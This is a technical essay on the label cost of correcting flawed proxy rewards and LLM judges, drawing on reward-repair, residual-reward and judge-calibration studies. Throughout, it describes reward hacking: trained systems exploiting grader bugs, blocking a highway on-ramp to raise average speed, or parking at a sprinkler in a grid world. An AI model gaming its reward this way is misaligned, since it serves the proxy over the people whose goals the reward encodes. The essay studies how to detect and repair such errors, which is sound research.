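Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of five known features, and the proxy is a large neural network that is right on average but makes irregular mistakes with a variance of 0.25. If the label noise has variance 1, learning the five weights from scratch takes about 100 labels to reach a squared error of 0.05.

The error $r - p$ consists entirely of the network's irregular mistakes. A linear correction can't represent them, so its squared error stays at 0.25 or above. A flexible correction can, but with five features and $\beta = 1$ in the formula for smooth functions, reaching a squared error of 0.05 takes about 280 times as many labels as reaching 0.25.

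*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a mixture of the true one and a spurious feature $s(x)$. Written with the symbols used here,

$$p = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,s, \qquad r - p = (1-\alpha)(r - s).$$

If $\alpha = 0.9$, the error is only a tenth of the size of $r - s$, but the correction still has to represent both $r$ and $s$. Representing $s$ is easy if it is the length of the answer and hard if it is a set of quirks of a neural network.

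In the five-feature example, two remedies need few or no extra labels. Because the proxy can score cases without labels, a developer can fit a five-feature linear function to its scores on a million unlabelled cases. Irregular mistakes that are unrelated to the features average out, and the fitted function replaces the network as the proxy. Alternatively, the developer can fit the five weights and a coefficient for the proxy together. This raises the number of unknowns from five to six and the number of labels needed from 100 to about 120. If the proxy adds nothing, its coefficient comes out near zero.

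### A rare error

Suppose a grader of computer programs is right except on the 0.1% of programs that exploit a bug in its tests. The correction could be as simple as subtracting ten points from these programs' scores, but learning it requires a label on at least one of them. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen programs include none of them is $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 labels. This number does not depend on the size of the function class.

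One label inside the region is rarely enough because labels are noisy. Detecting an error as large as the noise takes about 8 labels inside the region, which requires about 8,000 random labels. Comparisons find the region a little faster because each one involves two programs. About 1,500 random pairs give a 95% chance of including at least one exploit.

Tests of average accuracy easily miss an error confined to rare exploits. If one program in 1,000 is an exploit and the grader scores exploits ten points too high, this adds only 0.1 to the average squared error. A test on 1,000 random programs also has a 37% chance of containing no exploits.

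Learning the reward from scratch takes just as many labels to reach the region as learning a correction does. But without labels there, a correction usually leaves the proxy's inflated score in place. A reward learned from scratch scores the exploits like similar programs that people have labelled, which may well be a lower score.

If the proxy errs by scoring bad programs too high, its scores can help find the region where it is wrong. Suppose every exploit scores higher than any honest program. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random programs is then an exploit 63% of the time, so labeling a handful of top-scoring programs finds about as many exploits as labeling thousands of random ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose comparisons target such cases, argue that overly high scores account for most recorded examples of reward hacking.

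Labeling only the top-scoring outputs doesn't work if the proxy is too harsh. If the grader gives zero to correct programs written in an unusual style, these programs never appear among the top scores, and training steers the system away from them. Finding this error requires labeling randomly chosen programs or using examples from another source, such as human programmers.

### An error that moves

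The labels for a correction come from a policy's outcomes, but training on the corrected reward changes the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how training can shift probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while the true reward gets worse. If a developer has 1,000 labels from the old policy, and the new policy gives only answers of a kind that used to make up 1% of outputs, about ten of the labels are still relevant.

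A proxy that agrees well with the true reward on the old policy's outcomes can therefore fail badly on the new ones. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case when the two rewards have correlation $\rho$ on the outcomes of a reference policy. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

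$$\rho\,\bar p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar p^{\,2}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the new policy's average proxy score and $\chi^2$ measures how far its outcomes differ from the reference policy's. If the new policy keeps only a fraction $q$ of the old outcomes, $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$.

The table applies this to a policy that keeps only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores, for $\rho = 0.9$ and normally distributed scores.

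| Share of outcomes kept | Average proxy score | Worst-case change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | +0.52 |
| 1/20 | 2.06 | +0.18 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | −1.78 |

In the worst case, only mild selection is safe. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the true reward's variance unexplained by the proxy, and most of the disagreement could fall in the top 1% of outcomes. If the new policy produces outcomes that the reference policy never did, the correlation provides no guarantee.

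Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained systems on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Training often lowered the true reward even though the proxy correlated strongly with it. Larger networks also exploited errors that smaller ones did not. For example, only the larger networks blocked the highway on-ramp to raise the average speed. Enough labels to correct the proxy for one system may therefore be too few for a more capable one.

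The number of new labels the developer needs after the policy changes depends on the correction. A correction that takes eight points off long answers applies to any policy's answers if length causes the error. But one learned answer by answer helps little with new kinds of answers, so the developer has to collect labels for them, as when learning the reward from scratch.

### Equal scores for unequal cases

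A recalibration map can't separate answers that have the same proxy score. If two answers worth 90 and 50 both score 70, its best prediction for both is 70, which is 20 marks off for each. In general, the mean squared error that remains is the average variance of the true reward among cases with the same proxy score. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, this error is $1-\rho^2$ times the true reward's variance, or 51% of it when $\rho = 0.7$.

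More labels don't reduce this remainder, so learning from scratch eventually becomes more accurate than a recalibration map. For the 200-feature reward with variance 1, noise variance 1 and the best amount of shrinkage, learning from scratch with $n$ labels has a squared error of $200/(n+200)$. A straight-line map has a squared error of about $0.51 + 2/n$, so it is better only below about 185 labels.

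In the pandemic simulation of Pan and colleagues, the proxy combined infections with the severity of restrictions, while the true reward also included their political cost. The larger networks tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but imposing rules without a visible reason may cause unrest. Two policies can therefore tie on the proxy even when one has a much higher political cost.

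A correction that takes the whole case as input can separate such policies if the records contain something related to political cost. If they don't, neither a correction nor a reward learned from scratch can supply that information, so the developer has to record it.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort proxy errors into three types, which differ in how much a correction has to learn.

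| Type | Meaning | Example | What the correction has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The right qualities with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | One number for each wrong weight |
| Wrong concept | A different measure of the same idea | Average speed instead of commuting time | Two numbers if commuting times are on record, otherwise a model of commuting time |
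| Wrong scope | The right measure, taken only in some places | Speed near one junction instead of everywhere | The whole reward for the places left out |

Wrong weights are usually the easiest errors to correct, as with the weight on price in the Expedia data. Learning the correction takes fewer labels than learning the full reward unless most of the weights are wrong.

When the proxy measures the wrong concept, the correction has to replace that measure with another. This can be as hard as learning the reward if nobody has recorded the right measure. Pan and colleagues also count the missing political cost as a wrong-concept error.

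A proxy with the wrong scope has no information about the places it leaves out, and training moves the problem to those places. For example, if a city monitors speed only on its highways, a traffic controller can raise its score by sending congestion onto local streets. The correction then has to learn the reward for local streets from scratch.

In the experiments, training larger networks lowered the true reward for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. This fits the order of difficulty, but nine proxies are very few. The harm also depended on how hard the system optimised. In the Atari game, a wrong-weight proxy that had done no harm with larger networks lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

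### When nobody knows how good the proxy is

The estimator of Zhang and colleagues averages the proxy's weights with weights fitted to the labels. With 1,000 labels in the 200-feature example and a proxy error of norm 0.2, the best average is 83% proxy and has a squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.2 when learning from scratch. If the proxy error actually has norm 1, the same average causes what statisticians call negative transfer, with a squared error of 0.70, or 3.5 times the error of learning from scratch.

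Zhang and colleagues show that the error is not as hard to learn as the reward if the developer knows a limit on the distance between proxy and reward. *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning* (2021) shows that without this knowledge, the error is as hard to learn as the reward in the worst case. The developer needs labels to find out how close the proxy is to the reward. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) gives the example of two data sources, one of them identical to the target. No algorithm can tell which one it is without observations from the target.

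*Divide-and-shrink* (Wang and Lin, 2026) shows that testing the proxy on the labels, and keeping it unless the test finds an error, can have a larger expected squared error than using the labels alone. Suppose there is one unknown number, and its estimate from $n$ labels has a squared error of $1/n$. If the proxy is exactly right, testing at the 5% level and then choosing between the proxy and the label estimate reduces the squared error to about $0.28/n$. If the proxy is off by $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is too little to detect reliably with $n$ labels, it passes the test 48% of the time and the squared error rises to about $2.4/n$.

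It is safer to shrink the correction by an amount that depends on the labels. Let $\hat\delta$ be the difference between the weights fitted to the labels and the proxy's weights. For uncorrelated, standardised features and noise variance 1, the James–Stein estimator adds

$$\left(1 - \frac{d-2}{n\,\|\hat\delta\|^2}\right)\hat\delta$$

to the proxy's weights, where $\|\hat\delta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences. If the fitted weights are close to the proxy's, the factor is small and the proxy's weights hardly change. If they are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and the result is close to learning from scratch. A standard bound puts its squared error at no more than $2/n$ above that of the best possible shrinkage. Not knowing the quality of the proxy therefore costs about as much as two extra unknowns.

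| Method, 1,000 labels | Error of norm 0.2 | Error of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Proxy alone | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Fixed average, 83% proxy | 0.033 | 0.70 |
| James–Stein | at most 0.035 | at most 0.17 |

This protection needs at least three unknowns. With only one, any method that is more accurate than the labels alone when the proxy is right is less accurate than them for some other size of proxy error. Wang and Lin propose a related estimator for a wider range of problems and claim that its expected error is lower than that of the labels alone, however different the two populations are.

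The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error in each weight. If the error has norm 0.2 and is all in one weight, James–Stein removes only about 18% of the squared error, because it shrinks the correction to that weight by the same factor as the corrections to the 199 correct weights. The thresholding method for sparse errors has a squared error of about 0.012 in this case, compared with 0.033 for James–Stein. If the error is spread evenly over all 200 weights, thresholding misses it and is no better than the proxy alone.

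A developer who doesn't know which case applies can fit several candidates and use held-back labels to combine them. Li and colleagues do this with half of the labels and always include a candidate that ignores the proxy. Combining the candidates adds error that grows only with the logarithm of their number. With four candidates, 1,000 labels and noise variance 1, their bound is about 0.016 above the squared error of the best candidate. Holding back half of the labels adds more error, because fitting on only 500 labels raises the error of learning from scratch from 0.2 to 0.4. The method can therefore have twice the error of learning from scratch on all 1,000 labels, although Li and colleagues describe it as "not much worse".

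How the developer uses the held-back labels also matters. With 400 of them and a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between candidates are hard to detect. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) finds that picking the candidate with the lowest held-out error can be far from optimal. It also shows that a near-optimal choice is possible without knowing how similar the source and target are.

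Many proxies of unknown quality can be harder to use. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove that no algorithm can always make good use of many small datasets without knowing which ones are closest to the target. Knowing how the datasets rank by closeness is enough to get near the best result. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) extend the impossibility result to datasets of any size. However, their proof requires the number of datasets to grow exponentially with the size of each, so it does not rule out a good choice among, say, ten graders. For a few proxies, the logarithmic overhead found by Li and colleagues is more relevant.

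## How many labels have corrections saved in reinforcement learning?

In one set of simulated robot tasks, a proxy with a learned correction did better with 500 comparisons than a reward learned from scratch did with 1,250. Most experiments in reinforcement learning favour corrections in this way, but few measure how many labels each method needs to reach the same performance, and nearly all the labels come from programs or AI models. The experiments also don't show why corrections do better. The proxy's error may be easier to learn than the full reward, or the proxy may steer the system towards behaviour that is worth labelling.

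### Errors that need no repair

A policy can be good even if the reward it optimizes is inaccurate, as long as the best policy under that reward is also good under the true one. Some errors in the reward are therefore harmless, however complicated they are.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the best-known harmless kind in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add

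$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to the next situation $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The name for this addition is potential-based shaping.

For a car, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With $\gamma = 1$, driving from 10 metres away to 6 adds 4 to the reward, and driving back subtracts 4. Every route to the goal from 10 metres away gains 10 in total, so the added reward can't change how the routes rank. A proxy that rewards getting closer without penalizing moving away can change the ranking, because the car can collect 4 points repeatedly by driving back and forth.

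Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other reward added to the steps changes it in at least some tasks.

The complexity of the error can overstate the number of labels needed. If a proxy equals the true reward plus shaping with unrelated potentials for 1,000 situations, its error has about 1,000 unknowns, but none of them has to be learned because shaping doesn't change the best policy. Some labels may still go into learning them, depending on what people compare. If people compare two complete runs with the same start, end and length, the shaping adds the same total to both, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry offset. It usually doesn't cancel between two short clips. For example, shaping adds 4 to a clip of the car driving from 10 metres to 6, and 1 to a clip of it driving from 3 metres to 2. If the two clips have the same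 true reward, the correction has to be trained to remove the difference of 3.

### One wrong step can be enough

Other errors are tiny but ruin the policy. In a small grid world that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a robot has to water tomatoes by visiting them. The true reward function gives a reward only for the first visit to each tomato. The proxy is the same, except that it also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The best policy under the proxy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there.

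If each watered tomato and each step at the sprinkler were worth one point, watering all nine tomatoes would earn 9 points, and standing at the sprinkler for 90 of the 100 steps would earn 90. The reward is wrong only at the sprinkler, and deducting more than 0.9 points for each step there would make standing at it worth less than watering the tomatoes.

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows how few labels it can take to correct such an error. Suppose there is a single choice among 100 options, and the proxy ranks the worst option first and the best option second.

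- **Without a proxy**, it takes at least 99 reliable comparisons to be sure of the best option, because each of the other 99 has to lose at least once.
- **With the proxy and random pairs**, it takes 50 comparisons on average. The favourite appears in 2% of the pairs, and once it loses, lowering its score below its rival's leaves the second choice on top.
- **With the proxy and a chosen pair**, it takes one comparison, between the favourite and any better option.

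The proxy halves the number of comparisons, and choosing the pair well reduces it from 50 to one. However, the example depends on the proxy ranking the best option second.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a method around these ideas, Preference-Based Reward Repair. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected proxy.
2. Sample $k$ runs from this policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
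3. Collect a preference for each of the $k^2$ pairs that match a run from one policy with a run from the other.
4. Fit the correction again to all preferences collected so far.

They also changed the loss used to fit the correction. Write $p(\tau)$ and $g(\tau)$ for the proxy and the correction added up over a run $\tau$. Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way as the label, and $D^-$ the pairs that it ranks the other way. The loss is

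$$\mathcal{L}_{pref}(p+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{better})^2,$$

where $\tau_{better}$ is the run that the label prefers. The term $\mathcal{L}_{pref}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes $p + g$ to agree with the preferences. The sum over $D^+$ keeps the correction near zero where the proxy was already right.

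The sum over $D^-$ determines how the correction fixes a wrong ranking. Suppose the proxy gives one run 5 points and another 3, but the label prefers the second. The correction can reverse the ranking by raising the second run by more than 2 points or lowering the first by more than 2. Only raising the second run is penalised, so the correction mostly lowers the first. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly.

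Both $\lambda$ equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so the penalties shrink as these pairs accumulate. The method can therefore still learn another kind of correction if the labels require it.

Raising the reward of the preferred run can keep a robot from exploring, as happened in the tomato world. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but its runs nearly always beat runs in which the robot is at the sprinkler. With the Bradley–Terry loss alone, the correction gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and never looked for the other tomatoes.

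### Results and label counts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the tomato world and in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations of Pan and colleagues. The number of comparisons depends on the simulation:

| Simulation | What is wrong with the proxy | Runs compared per round | Comparisons per round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | 38 | 361 | 722 |
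| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | 38 | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | Measures the cost of treatment instead of health | 78 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 158 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours to label a single pandemic round. Many of the labels must also be redundant, since around a thousand reliable comparisons are enough to rank 158 runs completely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to compare every pair to limit the computation, because each round requires training a new policy.

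They compared the method with two methods that learn the reward from scratch. One chooses the pairs whose outcome it is least certain about, and the other keeps the policy close to the reference policy. They also compared it with the plain additive correction of Cao and colleagues, a version of that correction that stays close to the reference policy, and a policy that uses the uncorrected proxy with the same restriction.

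After two rounds, the repair method was well ahead of all the others in three of the four simulations. In the fourth, a traffic simulation, it tied with learning from scratch. Over the whole experiment, it matched or beat every other method in all four. Other methods sometimes caught up with more labels, but their performance fluctuated as labels were added. The results are learning curves, so they don't include a count of the labels each method needed to reach a given score.

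In the tomato world, after about 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch gave credit for every visit to a tomato instead of only the first, because the preferred runs always contained more visits. The best policy under that reward was to stay at one tomato. The proxy already contained the first-visit rule, so a correction didn't have to learn it. This is direct evidence that an error can be easier to learn than the reward, though only from one toy environment.

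Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the main comparison three times with different random seeds. They later ran it six more times and averaged the middle five of the nine results. In every simulation except traffic, the repair method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. This is a lenient test because there were several rounds and four alternatives. But from the second round on, the repair method's average was at least as high as every alternative's in all four simulations.

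A program generated the labels from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model, the same model that the methods assumed. Performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato world, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. For close pairs, doubling the noise means the same accuracy takes about four times as many labels. The researchers also chose the settings of both kinds of reward model using extra comparisons, which the label counts don't include. Some of these comparisons involved a policy trained on the true reward, and a developer without that reward would not have such a policy.

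The method needed more comparisons when the tomato proxy also penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, but it still did well. When the traffic proxy's only error was leaving out the reward for speed, one round of 361 comparisons repaired it.

The number of labels needed also depends on how long training lasts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The insulin correction was good enough only for the amount of training used to collect its labels.

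### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the policies used for comparisons fall short of the best policy. They assume that the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. When the environment's behaviour is known, the regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of the order of

$$C_1\left[(\kappa + BW)\,d + \kappa W\sqrt{\lambda d}\,\right]\sqrt{T},$$

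leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $W$ and $B$ limit the size of the true reward's weights and of the features, $\kappa$ is the Bradley–Terry factor from the bound of Zhan and colleagues, and $\lambda$ sets a small amount of shrinkage. $C_1$ is at least 1 and sets how readily the algorithm compares its policy with the reference policy instead of with a more informative one.

The bound matches that of an earlier method that learns the reward from scratch, except for the factor $C_1$, which makes it slightly looser. With $C_1 = 2$, guaranteeing the same average regret per comparison takes four times as many comparisons. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so it is the same for a nearly perfect proxy as for a useless one. The theorem therefore shows that correcting the proxy does little harm in the worst case, but not that it saves labels. To show a saving, a bound would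 have to assume something about the proxy's error, such as that it involves only a few of the $d$ features.

The theorem also doesn't cover the version used in the four simulations, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy because finding the most informative pair of policies is intractable for neural networks.

In a separate check, they ran the version of the algorithm that the theorem covers in three random environments, each with six states and three actions. Over 50,000 comparisons, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, as the theorem predicts. However, they had to make the algorithm far more confident than the theorem allows, because otherwise it could not rule out any of the 729 possible policies. The check did not include a method that learns from scratch.

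Another guarantee covers the version used in the simulations. Once its policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless labels and comparisons of every possible pair of runs. The policy can still be far from the best one, because once it beats the reference policy, the labels may agree with the corrected proxy and lead to no further correction.

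### Residual Reward Models with fewer labels

Cao and colleagues report the clearest label counts. They compared their Residual Reward Model, which adds a learned correction to the proxy, with PEBBLE, which learns the reward from preferences without a proxy. Before PEBBLE collects any labels, the robot explores for a while without a reward. The Residual Reward Model skips this phase and uses the proxy to guide the robot from the start.

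In most of the robot-arm tasks, both methods received 50 comparisons every 5,000 training steps, or 5,000 in total. Cao and colleagues then reduced either the size of the batches or their frequency:

| Comparisons per batch | Steps between batches | Total over 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
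| 5 | 5,000 | 500 |

PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with 5 comparisons per batch, and also with batches every 20,000 steps. Success rates with corrections to a hand-written proxy and to one written by a language model stayed at 85% or more throughout. The corrections did better with 500 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 1,250, which suggests that they reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of more than 2.5. This is a rough estimate because the two schedules differ, and a batch that arrives late in training can't help the robot earlier.

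A third proxy, learned from demonstrations, did much worse with small batches. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations covering only some of the situations the robot meets. In the other situations, the correction has to learn the reward without help from the proxy, and it can't do that with few labels.

Corrections also improved two other preference-based methods without changing the number of labels. One method used 2,000 or 5,000 comparisons, depending on the task, and the other used 1,000 or 100.

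On a walking task with a budget of 500 comparisons, the correction to a poor proxy learned more slowly than the correction to a simpler proxy that only penalised leaning over. The poor proxy, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, added points for posture to points for speed, so a robot standing still collected half of the maximum reward. The true reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. The correction had to remove part of the reward for standing before the robot had much incentive to walk.

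Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. A program labeled 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. The table gives success rates on the real robot.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33% | 45% |
| Reach a cube | 100,000 | 93% | 93% |
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
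| Pick up a cube and carry it | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

In the easiest task, the two methods performed equally well after 1,000 comparisons, so the correction saved few labels or none. In the hardest task, PEBBLE never succeeded. Labels increase with training steps in this setup, so the table doesn't show whether PEBBLE failed because it had too few labels or too few training steps.

### Wrong labels and human labels

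Real labels contain mistakes, so Cao and colleagues tested the button-pressing task with two kinds of imperfect label. In one, a program chose between clips with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which makes errors likely only when the clips are about equally good. In the other, the program reversed 10% or 15% of otherwise correct answers, regardless of how hard the comparison was. The table gives final success rates in percent.

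| Method | Bradley–Terry labels | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Correction to a hand-written proxy | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Correction to a proxy by a language model | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Correction to a proxy from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The Bradley–Terry column uses PEBBLE and 300,000 steps, while the other two columns use a different preference-based method and 500,000 steps, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

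Reversing 10% of the labels reduces their average signal to 80%, and about 1.6 times as many labels would make up for that. The reversed labels hurt learning from scratch far more than this. One likely reason is that a reversed answer to an easy comparison produces a very large gradient, since the Bradley–Terry model assigns almost no probability to such an answer. A frozen proxy limits the damage because wrong labels can't change it. But with 15% reversed, even the corrections failed more than half of the time.

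The only test with human labels is small. Five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window, with 400 comparisons per run and five runs. The proxy measured only the distance between the robot's hand and the window. With the correction, the robot learned faster than with PEBBLE and succeeded more often. But the screen also showed each clip's total reward from the simulator, for the volunteers to use when they were unsure. In some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, but their labels were still not independent of the simulator's reward, so this is a weaker test than one with purely human judgement.

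### Labels from a vision-language model

CoRe, a system by Ni and colleagues, corrects a reward that a language model writes in code. It used 500 labels from a vision-language model for each robot-arm task, while earlier methods used between 4,900 and 21,000. The table gives the average success rate over seven tasks. For the rows on CoRe's separate parts, I assume that Ni and colleagues used the same 500 labels.

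| Method | Labels per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| PrefVLM | 21,000 | 18.6% |
| RL-VLM-F | 5,000 | 56.8% |
| ERL-VLM | 4,900 | 37.0% |
| CoRe, learned reward alone | 500 | 59.0% |
| CoRe, code reward alone | 500 | 83.4% |
| CoRe, both | 500 | 99.0% |

With no code reward to correct, CoRe's learned reward did about as well with 500 labels as RL-VLM-F did with 5,000, so most of the reduction in labels does not come from the proxy. Ni and colleagues got more information from each label by showing the vision-language model short videos instead of single images and asking it which moments mattered most.

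The proxy accounts for the increase from 59% to 99% with the same number of labels. This doesn't show how many labels the proxy saves, because Ni and colleagues did not test the learned reward alone with more labels.

The labels also helped improve the proxy itself. In each round, the language model wrote four candidate rewards, and CoRe kept the one that agreed best with the preferences collected so far. With the code reward alone, the success rate was 53% before these rounds and 83% after four. Choosing among four candidates takes far fewer labels than fitting a neural network.

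When the vision-language model expressed a preference between two videos, it chose the one closer to completing the task only about 77% of the time. Cao and colleagues' corrections did badly even with just 15% of labels reversed. The difference may be that the model mostly errs when two videos are almost equally good, and those errors do less harm than randomly reversed labels.

CoRe's labels are also cheap. A full run cost about $0.37 in model access, so needing fewer labels helps here mainly by shortening training.

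### Does the proxy help by steering exploration?

A system trained on a proxy reaches parts of a task that an untrained one rarely reaches. For example, a robot whose proxy rewards it for approaching a cube soon produces clips in which it touches the cube, and people can then compare good and bad ways of handling it. This could reduce the number of labels needed even if the proxy's error were as hard to learn as the full reward.

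Several results fit this explanation. In Cao and colleagues' cube-picking task, the proxy measured only the distance from the hand to the cube. Up to three-quarters of the true reward was for bringing the cube to its goal, so the correction still had to learn most of the reward. The robot trained with the correction succeeded 85% of the time when PEBBLE had not succeeded once. A robot that never lifts the cube produces no examples for learning the reward for carrying it.

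Tasks with camera images give similar evidence. One proxy was −1 when the robot's hand left a corridor between its starting point, the object and the target, and 0 inside, so the error inside the corridor was identical to the true reward. Learning the correction still did better than PEBBLE, which had no proxy. The proxy must have helped mainly by keeping the robot in the corridor, where a successful run would take place.

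By contrast, the proxy in the tomato world misdirected exploration. Cao and colleagues' plain additive correction did badly there even after many comparisons. Training began with a policy that walked to the sprinkler, and that policy's runs were compared only with one another. The runs differed mainly in how many tomatoes the robot passed on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes. The next policy returned to the same area, and the robot never reached the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

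Preference-Based Reward Repair learns the same kind of additive correction, but from comparisons between the current policy's runs and those of a reference policy. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well, since the results hardly changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised policy. They argue that the reference policy matters because of the situations it visits. When they instead took half of the comparisons from pairs of runs by the current policy, early performance fell in two of the four simulations.

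However, exploration is only part of the explanation. The repair method's additional penalties, which keep the correction small where the proxy was right, also contributed. When the method chose pairs the same way but used only the Bradley–Terry loss, it was less stable and scored lower in all four simulations. Adding the penalties to the plain additive correction made it as label-efficient as the repair method only in the traffic simulation.

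Experiments with deliberately bad proxies are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a proxy, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the object. With the standard budget of 5,000 comparisons, the robot trained on the corrected proxy still reached 100% success. Correcting random proxies also worked.

The reversed proxy has a scale error that one number can fix. The network that learns the correction receives the proxy's score as an input, so it only has to learn to subtract a multiple of that score. The corrected reward agreed with nearly 100% of the true preferences within 50,000 steps, or about 500 comparisons. In another task, door unlocking, learning a correction to the reversed proxy was slower than PEBBLE, so the misleading proxy was still a disadvantage there.

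Random proxies contain no useful information about the reward, so the correction must have learned all of it. The success with random proxies shows that 5,000 comparisons are enough to learn the full reward in an easy task, but not that a bad proxy saves labels. In the tomato world, the repair method did not reach near-optimal performance when its proxy was a random neural network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning the reward from scratch in that situation.

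The comparisons with methods that learn from scratch mix the two possible benefits. In each of them, the proxy both decided which behaviour people saw and formed part of the learned reward. Separating the two would take an experiment with four versions:

| | Reward learned from scratch | Proxy plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs chosen without the proxy** | PEBBLE and similar methods | Not tested |
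| **Pairs from a policy trained on the proxy** | Not tested | Residual Reward Models, Preference-Based Reward Repair, CoRe |

The most useful missing version, in the bottom left, would train a policy on the proxy, collect comparisons of the policy's behaviour, and fit a whole new reward to them. If this took as few labels as a correction, a developer could use the proxy to decide what to label without relying on its scores. If it took many more, the correction would save labels because the proxy's error is easier to learn than the full reward.

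## How many labels does it take to correct a language model judge?

One or two hundred human ratings are usually enough to put a language model judge's scores on the human scale. Predicting how a person would rate each answer is much harder, and it may be impossible with any number of ratings if the correction uses only the judge's score.

A judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, like the automatic grader for GDPval. Its score is a proxy reward, and a person's rating of the same answer is a label. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from occupations they had experience in. On the scale of 1 to 9, a 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the test answers at least a 7, while the share among the judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Yet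 25 of the 33 judges ordered pairs of answers the same way the workers did at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

The number of labels the developer needs depends on what the corrected scores are for. The easiest target is the average human rating of a set of answers, which is one number. Matching the human scale is harder, because the corrected scores must also be spread out like human ratings, so that the judge gives a 7 as often as people do. The hardest target is the human rating of each answer.

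A correction can succeed on one target and fail on others. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) gives the example of replacing every score with the average human rating. The average is then exactly right, but the scale has collapsed to one value and the scores give no information about individual answers.

### The average rating

Suppose a judge has scored $N$ answers, and people have rated a random $n$ of them. Write $j_i$ for the judge's score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ for the human rating. The prediction-powered estimator takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds its average error on the labelled ones:

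$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - j_i).$$

If the judge's average score over 10,000 answers is 5.6, and people rate 100 of these answers 1.2 points higher than the judge on average, the corrected estimate is 6.8. This additive correction has one unknown, the average gap between people's ratings and the judge's. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's scores cancel on average between the 5.6 and the correction.

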